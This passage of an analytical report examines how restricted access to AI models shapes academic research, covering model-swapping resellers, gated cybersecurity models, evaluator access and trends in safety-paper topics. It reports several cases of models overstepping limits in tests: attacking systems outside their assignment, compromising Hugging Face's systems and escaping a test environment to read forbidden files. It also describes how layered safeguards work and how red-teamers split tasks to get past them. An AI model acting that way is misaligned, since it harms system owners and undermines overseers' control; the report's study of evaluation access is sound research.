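| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 |

The mismatches are too common to be noise. When Zhang and colleagues tried the software on six endpoints of their own, three serving the claimed model and three serving a different one, it wrongly flagged a correct endpoint in 3% of trials and missed a swap in 5%. At a 3% error rate, 24 correct endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The statistical test by Gao and colleagues, which checks only whether two sets of answers could come from the same model, also found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons with the official APIs.

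The identity of the substitute model is much less certain than the finding that it differs from the official one. The software has to pick one of its 60 reference models, even if the actual model isn't among them. The GPT-5 sold by resellers A and E resembled GLM-4-9B only loosely, and it scored just two to eight points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which a model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly do.

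Four of the 11 mismatches also point to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which is odd if the motive was to cheat. Reseller H charged $2.18 per million output tokens for GPT-5 mini, while OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5. If H had supplied GPT-5, it would have lost money on every request unless it could get access far below the list price, so the fingerprint may be wrong in this case. Reseller A, however, charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and could have supplied the newer model at a profit.

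A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal performance either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, yet its medical score more than halved. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. That may not fully explain the fall, since DeepSeek-Chat got about 73% of the same questions right without a reasoning stage. The three resellers' scores were almost identical, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or a setting that none of them passed on correctly.

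Ordinary benchmarks can also miss a swap. Qwen2.5-7B, which the team tested directly, scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the 44.6% of the official GPT-4o mini. The two differed clearly only on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o mini scored 14.4%. Paying more does not protect the customer either, because price did not predict how much accuracy an endpoint lost.

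These measurements cover three resellers during a few months of 2025. The other 14 may be better or worse, and a reseller can change its supplier between requests.

### Alternatives to an unverified model

Zhang and colleagues recommend official access wherever researchers can get it. A team in an excluded country could ask a co-author in a supported one to run the queries, or use an open-weight model on its own computers when it does not need the strongest model. A team that has to use a reseller should publish the web address, the dates and the raw answers, and repeat the identity checks every day or every few thousand requests. It should not attribute results to a named model if the endpoint has failed any check.

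This advice is hard to follow because most of the checks compare the reseller's answers with official ones, which the team cannot collect. Providers could remove that obstacle cheaply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers offer a small service that only verifies a model's identity, designed to comply with export controls. Until then, a colleague with official access could publish reference answers, though these would be useful only while the provider kept the model unchanged.

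Zhang and colleagues assume that repeating an affected study would cost $50 to $500 in tokens per paper, plus about $2,000 of a researcher's time. A standard credit grant would cover the tokens, but the authors who most need one often work in countries where they cannot apply.

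## Frontier models released to selected users in 2026

Until 2026, researchers in supported countries who could pay for the tokens could usually test a company's strongest model soon after its release. In April 2026, however, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs to attack them. In September, OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to the public but reserved its most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers.

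### Who could use Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview through a program for defending important software. The launch partners were the Linux Foundation and ten companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. None of the named partners was a university. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more places for organisations that met its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and few university departments run systems on that scale.

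Some academics used the model anyway. For *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested Mythos Preview at Carnegie Mellon University under a collaboration agreement. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested it with safeguards disabled. Academics from three US universities and a Max Planck institute designed the *ExploitGym* benchmark. Their co-authors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and these companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some experiments. Both groups therefore depended on an arrangement with the company whose model they were testing.

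Academics could buy GPT-6 Astra like any other customer. OpenAI first gave it to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But OpenAI at first admitted only "alpha testers" for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to widen access through its Daybreak Blue program. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't tell whether a university is among them.

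### One model sold as two products

Anthropic now offers its strongest models in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 is for the public and has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A probe screens the model's activations for signs of cybersecurity work, and a second model then decides whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests.

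A test through a service of this kind measures the model and its safeguards together. If the safeguards block a share *b* of the tasks, the measured success rate is

S = (1 − b)·m + b·f

where m is the model's success rate on the tasks that reach it and f is the older model's success rate on the blocked ones. Suppose the new model can solve 60% of a set of security tasks and the older one 15%. If the safeguards block everything, the researcher measures 15%. If they block a random half, she measures 37.5%. With the fallback switched off, the figures would be 0% and 30%. None of these results tells her that the model can solve 60%.

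Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5.1's safeguards triggered consistently in every cybersecurity evaluation the company tried. Anthropic did not report the model's scores on these evaluations because they would have been nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. An academic who ran the same tests and published the results as Fable 5.1's would mostly have measured Opus 4.8.

Looser safeguards can also make a model look more capable. Anthropic blocked searches for flaws in source code on Fable 5 but allows them on Fable 5.1, so a researcher who tested both public models would probably have recorded a large improvement. In one of Anthropic's internal tests without safeguards, however, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, about the same as its predecessor's 80.0%.

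The problem is much smaller in other subjects. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. Academics can likewise treat a study of honesty or flattery in a Fable model as evidence about the corresponding Mythos model, as long as the safeguards don't interfere.

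Anthropic measured the refusal rates it published for Fable 5.1 on harmful requests without the additional safeguards that apply to customers. An outside researcher who sent the same requests through the public API could get a different rate, even if both measurements were correct.

### What evaluators with special access received

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had ten business days of API access to Mythos 5.1 before its release and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and arranged an interview with one of its researchers. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR relied partly on a source that it said it could not disclose, so another evaluator with the same API access could not retrace the whole assessment.

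Anthropic also hired companies to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on this and sent more than 6,500 requests, while 10a Labs sent more than 6,700. An academic could send as many requests through an ordinary account, but might lose the account before finishing.

Government testers have had access that ordinary customers cannot buy. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Academics could not have produced this finding through the public API, where the classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring might have stopped the model first.

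They can't check it either, though a check would be useful because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had reported nearly the opposite result four weeks earlier. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard security tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The two evaluations used different tasks and perhaps different versions of Astra, so both results may be right. To find out why they disagree, someone would have to run both tests on the same version of each model, with the same safeguards switched off.

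### Routes to wider access

Anthropic has opened its restricted models to many more people since October 2026. Its *Cyber Verification Program* offers applicants three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
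| Red Team | Writing exploits, authorised attacks on systems | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None; reviewed with the US government |

Universities can apply as organisations, and an independent researcher can apply for the Defense level with a passport and a paid subscription. This is a large change from April, but it is least useful to researchers who want to measure dangerous abilities. Writing exploits requires the Red Team level. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from company red teams, testing firms and government teams, but has no category for university research groups. Applicants at that level also need background checks and devices that their organisation controls, which could be difficult for a laboratory whose students use their own laptops. Approved users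 may work on their own organisation's systems or do independent bug bounty research. It is unclear whether either use covers running a published benchmark on other people's software.

Even approved researchers would measure a model together with whatever safeguards remain at their access level. Their access would also depend on decisions beyond Anthropic's control. Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 for a time because of export controls, then restored it for a set of US organisations with the US government's approval. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access, which may exclude universities in some countries regardless of their conduct.

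Another route began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to having third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see far more than API customers do, but academics would qualify only if a company or its chosen evaluation body selected them. Professors with teaching duties would also find it harder than full-time evaluators to work inside a company.

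The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more promising for universities. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable models they have on the market. This includes the versions with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' reasoning. Developers also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Academics can qualify, but each developer sets the selection criteria and can make them stricter for versions without safeguards. The code allows exceptions for models that are no riskier than ones already assessed.

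California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how far outside evaluators took part in testing a new model, but it doesn't require them to give outsiders access to their models. A state could make audits compulsory, but an audit law normally gives access to the auditor the company hires. A university group would have to be that auditor to get access, and it might then have to keep its findings confidential.

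### The security case for restriction

Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview, working almost entirely without human guidance, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker needs only one flaw, but maintainers have to fix them all and get users to install the fixes. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have exploited flaws before anyone had fixed them. By June, the first 50 or so partners had used their early access to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

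Ordinary research precautions may also be inadequate, because testing such a model can produce a working exploit. When OpenAI ran Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model found two previously unknown ones and used them in an attack. A university group that ran the same test could end up with an exploit for software on billions of devices. It would then have to protect its records from theft and report the flaws before anyone else found them.

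The model may also break out of the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, although Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. A university laboratory with one system administrator would be unlikely to contain such agents better than OpenAI did. Each additional group with access also adds accounts that criminals or foreign intelligence services could steal.

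This is a strong argument for admitting few people under strict conditions, but a weaker one for letting the developer alone choose them. A small number of academic teams could work in a secure facility, for instance at a government institute, without adding much risk.

### How much to trust results that outsiders cannot check

Developers have an interest in how their models score. OpenAI regards sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, so an alarming result can also serve as advertising, while a reassuring result helps a company justify a release. These incentives are reasons for somebody else to repeat the measurements, although they do not show that any published figure is wrong.

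Outside researchers could check specific results. When Anthropic ran ExploitGym on Mythos 5.1, the model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. Since judge models often favour their own output, another group could test whether a different judge would change the number of exploits counted as using that flaw. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the records and decided that one was permitted work and that the other ten came from splitting a task into requests its policy allows. That may be fair, but the public has only Anthropic's description of the conversations.

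Researchers have to take less on trust when a claim is about an individual software flaw. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and anyone can now inspect the repair. For flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions. These are short codes computed from the text, and they will later show whether Anthropic changed it. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) turned six of the publicly described flaws into a test that researchers can run on models they can access. The test can show whether those models find the same flaws, but not whether Mythos Preview found them without human help.

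Success rates are harder to accept on a developer's word, because they depend on every run, including the failures. Lee and Brumley's results are better evidence than a developer's own report, since a university team ran the tests and a program graded them. Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program for 18 of 41 known flaws, while none of the eight public models did so for any flaw in the main set-up. Lee and Brumley released their code and the records for the public models, but not the records for Mythos Preview. The Cyber Verification Program doesn't include Mythos Preview, because its Mythos models start with version 5.1. To repeat the Mythos Preview tests, a second team would need its own agreement with Anthropic and about $25,000 in tokens, at an average of $204 for each of 123 runs.

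## How access conditions steered academic safety research

When academics can't run a planned experiment on a closed frontier model, they can drop the question, replace it with one they can study through text output, or move the experiment to an open-weight model. Access limits change which topics the field studies only if researchers often drop or replace their questions. If they mostly switch models, they keep their topics but learn less about the systems most people use.

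Researchers with only API access can easily count refusals, try jailbreaks, test for flattery or bias and have a judge model grade the answers, but they cannot study a frontier model's internal mechanisms, the effects of its training or its behaviour without safeguards. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, lists eight ways of using models in research. Five need the weights, including compressing a model and training it further on general text. Two more, fine-tuning and the study of internals, mostly need them. Only one does not, though it could still account for most published papers.

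If access conditions strongly influenced which safety topics academics studied, topics suited to API access should displace other topics, and the mix of topics should change after a provider opens or closes a form of access.

### Topics in published safety papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety was a main goal of 2,182 papers, and ethics (subjects such as fairness and privacy) was a main goal of 4,226.

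| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Scores computed automatically | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Design of attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Audit of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Studies with people | 1.1% | 10.5% |

Interpretability was the largest safety subject in Silva's sample, with 34.9% of papers, ahead of red-teaming with 19.3% and alignment training with 18.2%. Closed APIs mostly rule out interpretability and alignment training, yet the two made up more than half of the papers, so many researchers evidently had the weights of some model. This contradicts the simplest version of the claim that closed APIs pushed researchers away from studying the inside of models. Silva did not record which models the researchers used, and the sample includes papers by company staff, who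 can access the weights of their companies' closed models, so we can't tell from it how many academics switched to open weights.

Limited access is a more plausible explanation for the shortage of work on deployed systems, but the ethics papers weaken the case for it. Ethics researchers deal with the same AI companies and contracts, yet they used evidence from deployed systems six times as often as safety researchers did, and audits twelve times as often. The comparison is imperfect because some of the systems ethics researchers study, such as medical or hiring software, are not language models. Silva attributes the gap to the safety field's narrow idea of whose harm counts.

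Only 28 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming or the control of untrusted models. Access limits may have contributed to this low number, because public versions of frontier models refuse many of the requests such studies need. But these subjects are also young, and company laboratories and research nonprofits publish much of their work outside conferences.

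Silva also found that safety research moved over the six years from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them. That shift is consistent with the spread of chatbot APIs, but researchers could hardly have studied jailbreaks before there were popular chatbots that refused requests. The trend also starts from only 34 safety papers in 2020.

### Open and closed models in research

Other surveys record which models researchers use, though none singles out safety papers. *Open and Closed Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) counted 6,198 papers posted up to June 2024 that named a specific model in the title or abstract. Of these, 48% named only closed models, 37% only open ones and 15% both. A paper can name a model without using it, so these shares only approximate usage.

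In *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025) examined 177 experiments with language models in papers from the main track of ICSE, a leading software engineering conference.

| Year | Only open models | Only commercial models | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68.8% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 2024 | 45.5% | 23.6% | 30.9% |
| 2025 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 46.7% |

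Many of the papers that used only open models in 2023 used small, older ones such as CodeBERT. Researchers were not choosing open models to resist commercial APIs. CodeBERT appeared in 34% of papers in 2023 and 13% in 2025, when GPT-4 appeared in half. A follow-up study, *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Kyrkos and colleagues, 2026), found that 21.2% of main-track papers from 2023 to 2026 used only commercial models. The two counts used slightly different inclusion rules, but together they suggest that exclusive use of commercial models stopped growing after 2025.

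*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), the largest count, covers all of science and found, among 21 million full texts, 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model as a research tool or object of study. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, when 44.0% used an open-weight family. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices.

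Most papers used several model families. Of these, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family in 2026, and 64.6% included GPT. Researchers who compare models therefore often don't have to choose between open and closed ones. They can measure behaviour on both and use the open models for experiments that require weights.

Model preferences also differ by field. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) cites a study in which papers in the behavioural and social sciences disproportionately used closed models, even though powerful open ones existed. Access can't easily explain this, since anyone could have downloaded the open models, although running them takes skills that are less common in those fields.

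### What happened when access changed

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from OpenAI's opening of a ChatGPT API on March 1, 2023. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies from roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release and found 212 that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Ninety had used the chat website, most before the API opened. Website use then fell quickly, although some researchers, especially those doing small case studies, kept using the site because it was free.

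Switching from OpenAI's website to its API improved the research. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on website conversations but not on API data, so the 90 studies that used the website had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets to possible training. A later model might have scored well on those tests because it had seen them. Balloccu and colleagues examined how researchers ran their experiments but did not test whether the API also changed the questions researchers asked.

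Individual discoveries can show that access made a question answerable. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and they could edit a reasoning model's written reasoning after DeepSeek released open-weight models. But these cases can't show how many similar projects never started, or whether the researchers would otherwise have studied the same question in another model.

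Chinese universities allow a rough comparison because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell direct API access in China. Dunivin examined papers that used a single model family, adjusting for publication date and field. In 2026, an estimated 52% of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used an open-weight family, compared with 28% of papers with no observed link to China. Chinese models account for the whole gap, since papers from Chinese institutions used other open-weight models slightly less often than papers with no observed link.

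One would expect this pattern if missing access pushed researchers towards the best available substitute, but language, price and local ties would also produce it, and Dunivin says the data cannot separate these causes. In 2023, only about 2% of the papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight family. The share reached 37% in 2026, after much better models appeared, so the quality of the substitute seems to matter as well as the lack of access.

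None of these studies isolates the effect of access on research topics. The number of safety papers in Silva's sample grew from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Over the same period, open-weight models improved, AI drew more public attention, and new safety institutes opened. Any of these changes could have affected what people studied.

OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service in January 2027 will allow a better test. A team could count papers on how fine-tuning affects safety, whichever model they use, and compare them with papers on jailbreaks, which need only prompts. If both subjects would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the expected number of fine-tuning papers is

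F_expected = F_before × (J_after / J_before)

where F counts the fine-tuning papers and J the jailbreak papers. Suppose jailbreak papers rise from 200 to 300 a year and fine-tuning papers from 100 to 110. The expected number is 150, so about 40 papers are missing, and researchers may have dropped or replaced those questions. If fine-tuning papers also rise by half but nearly all use open-weight models, researchers have switched models and kept their topic. The team would have to allow for delays in publication, and for the possibility that interest in fine-tuning was fading anyway.

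### Other reasons for the same choices

Computing cost is hard to separate from access. In early 2022, the largest freely downloadable language models had 6 to 20 billion parameters, according to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Companies were building models 10 to 100 times larger. Much larger open-weight models exist now, but many groups can't run them. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) notes that Qwen-8B, a relatively small model, needs about 8 gigabytes of memory just to load. At the same rate, a trillion-parameter model would need 1,000 gigabytes. Even if Anthropic published the weights of its best model, most departments would need someone else's computers to study it.

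Researchers do worry about money. In 2025, Williams and colleagues sent a questionnaire to researchers who had written the ICSE papers and received 57 replies. Respondents reported spending between $200 and $50,000 on commercial models in the past year. When asked whether they could sustain such costs, 56% said they did not know and 9% expected that they couldn't. They were more confident about sustaining the costs of open models, although some had spent up to $40,000 on hardware. Williams and colleagues did not ask about abandoned projects, so the replies do not show whether costs changed anyone's research topic. The closest evidence is still the informal reports of self-censorship from supporters of a research safe harbor.

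Lower prices can also lead researchers to use open-weight models, even when providers don't restrict access to closed ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an economic study of usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. A team that pays for a closed model when a comparable open one is available must therefore have a reason other than price.

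One possible reason is pressure from reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to major language technology conferences, tells reviewers not to ask authors for closed models as baselines, which suggests that some reviewers do. A researcher who expects such a request may include GPT regardless of her research question. This could help explain why GPT still appears in so many comparisons, but it doesn't explain why interpretability is so popular.

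Careers and prestige could pull academics towards the companies' subjects even if every model were open. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) estimates that a company paper has up to about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, against less than 2% for a university paper, after accounting for topic. It also notes that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories. A student who hopes to work at one of these companies has a reason to study what it studies. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) analysed 16,979 papers and found that joint projects between companies and universities tended to follow the companies' topics.

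The influence of funders is harder to trace. Silva argues that developers' safety frameworks, which focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, determine which evaluations get built and therefore which research can win funding. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about such risks, which suggests that this influence on academics is not strong. Companies' credits may matter more for which model a researcher studies. In the 2025 questionnaire, free credits and collaboration with industry made up 24% of the answers about how researchers planned to pay for commercial models.

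Finally, a model with hundreds of millions of users is worth studying because so many people use it. Michaelov and colleagues point out that researchers examined gender bias in Google Translate, also a closed product, before chatbots became popular. Those researchers clearly did not choose it because they lacked access to its internals. The same is true of much research on chatbots that flatter users or give bad medical advice.

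Access conditions therefore explain which models academics studied better than which topics they chose. They probably affected topic choice most for questions that open-weight models can't be used to answer, such as how a particular company's training choices affect its models or how its strongest model behaves before safeguards are added.

### When findings on open-weight models carry over

Switching to an open-weight model costs little if the result also holds for frontier models. Whether it does depends on what the researcher claims.

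Failure rates measured on open-weight models are a poor guide to those of proprietary models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 26 proprietary and 46 open-weight models and found median violation rates of 23.7% and 72.8%, respectively. The middle half of the proprietary results lay entirely below the open-weight median, so the gap did not come from a few excellent models. A team that tested only open-weight models would have greatly overestimated the violation rate of a typical proprietary one. Part of the difference may come from age and size, since an old snapshot of GPT-3.5 had a violation rate of 93.3%, as high as those of the worst open-weight models.

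Findings that a failure exists carry over from open-weight to closed models better than measurements of how often it occurs. Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o and in open-weight models from several companies, and jailbreaks that researchers found using the gradients of open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the health attendant study, both groups broke the rules often enough to matter. Open-weight models are therefore useful for discovering a problem and developing a test for it, but researchers have to repeat the test on a closed model to learn how common the problem is there.

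Claims about mechanisms are the hardest to transfer to closed models because outsiders can't look inside them. Even among open models, the features linked to emergent misalignment differed from one model to the next. Qwen's popularity adds to this difficulty. If half of the single-family studies of open-weight models use Qwen, researchers could mistake an effect of Alibaba's training for a property of language models in general. Testing a second family would catch many such errors.

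Researchers can still test indirectly whether a closed model shares a mechanism found in an open one. Suppose a team finds that an open model stops refusing harmful requests in long conversations because an internal feature fades, and that repeating the safety instructions every ten messages restores the feature. The team can try the same remedy on a closed model through its API. If the refusals return, the closed model may share the mechanism, although a different mechanism could respond the same way. If they don't, the explanation probably doesn't apply to that product, or its filters hide the effect.

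The gap in ability between open and closed models has narrowed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research that put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a lag of about four months. Many academic papers take longer than that to go from first experiment to publication, so the delay matters little for general questions.

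The delay matters more when the question is whether a new ability is dangerous. With a four-month lag, academics without access to Claude Mythos Preview would have waited from April until about August 2026 for an equally capable open model. The lag for attacks on software may also differ from the average across benchmarks. Similar benchmark scores are also weak evidence of similar safety, because two equally capable models can have very different training against misuse. A result about Qwen may therefore not hold for Claude, even if the two are equally capable.

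Even with good open models, academics depend on companies. Developers usually withhold their training data, and they can stop releasing weights, although models already downloaded remain available. Dunivin concludes that the move from GPT to Qwen and DeepSeek spreads scientists' dependence across more suppliers but does not end it.

### Norms for using closed models

Several researchers have proposed that academics use closed models less, or at least explain why they use them. Rogers and colleagues argued in 2023 that closed models make bad baselines, and Palmer, Smith and Spirling asked researchers to explicitly justify any use of a proprietary model. Under ACL Rolling Review's milder guidance, authors may still use closed models, but reviewers may not demand them. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed language models.

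A closed baseline can mislead. In some studies that Balloccu and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested open models on a whole benchmark but a closed model on only a sample of it. In others, they compared the closed model with nothing else. A reader can't tell from such results which model is better. Michaelov and colleagues would still allow a closed model as an unstable upper limit, to show that some system can reach a certain score. Machine translation researchers have long used Google Translate this way.

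To put such norms into practice, Michaelov and colleagues offer a checklist that journal editors and conference chairs could require with each submission. Researchers would state why they need a closed model, how using it threatens their conclusions and what they have done about those threats. The need is easy to justify in a study of whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to teenagers, because ChatGPT is the subject, but harder to justify in a study that uses GPT only to show that a new prompting method works.

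The case against strict norms is that APIs let people without large computers do research on the strongest models, and there is some evidence for this. Movva and colleagues found that half of all first authors in 2023 were entering language model research from other areas of computer science. At ICSE in 2026, 28.8% of papers involving institutions new to the conference relied only on commercial models, compared with 18.4% of papers from established institutions alone. But the first group had only 59 papers, and 24 of the 64 new institutions were companies, which tend to prefer commercial models anyway.

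Other data from ICSE suggest that APIs have not spread this research very widely. Between 2023 and 2026, institutions in China or the United States took part in 73.9% of the 456 papers that used language models. These papers involved 38 countries, while the 766 papers without language models involved 47. The difference in countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because a larger set of papers usually includes more countries.

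Michaelov and colleagues answer that easy access has little value if nobody can rely on the conclusions. They also point to ways of using open-weight models without buying hardware. Commercial hosts run them cheaply, and some return log-probabilities. Researchers can study internal states remotely through the National Deep Inference Fabric, which now has a European counterpart, eDIF. These options help researchers who study how language models work in general, but not those who study what a particular company's product does to its users.

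Requiring researchers to justify their use of closed models is easier to defend than a ban, because a newcomer could meet the requirement with a paragraph, whereas a ban would end many studies of the systems that affect the most people. Reviewers could also ask for a run on at least one open-weight model, which adds little expense when open models cost a tenth as much. That request would be reasonable for a claim about language models in general, but unnecessary for a study solely of how one commercial service treats its users.
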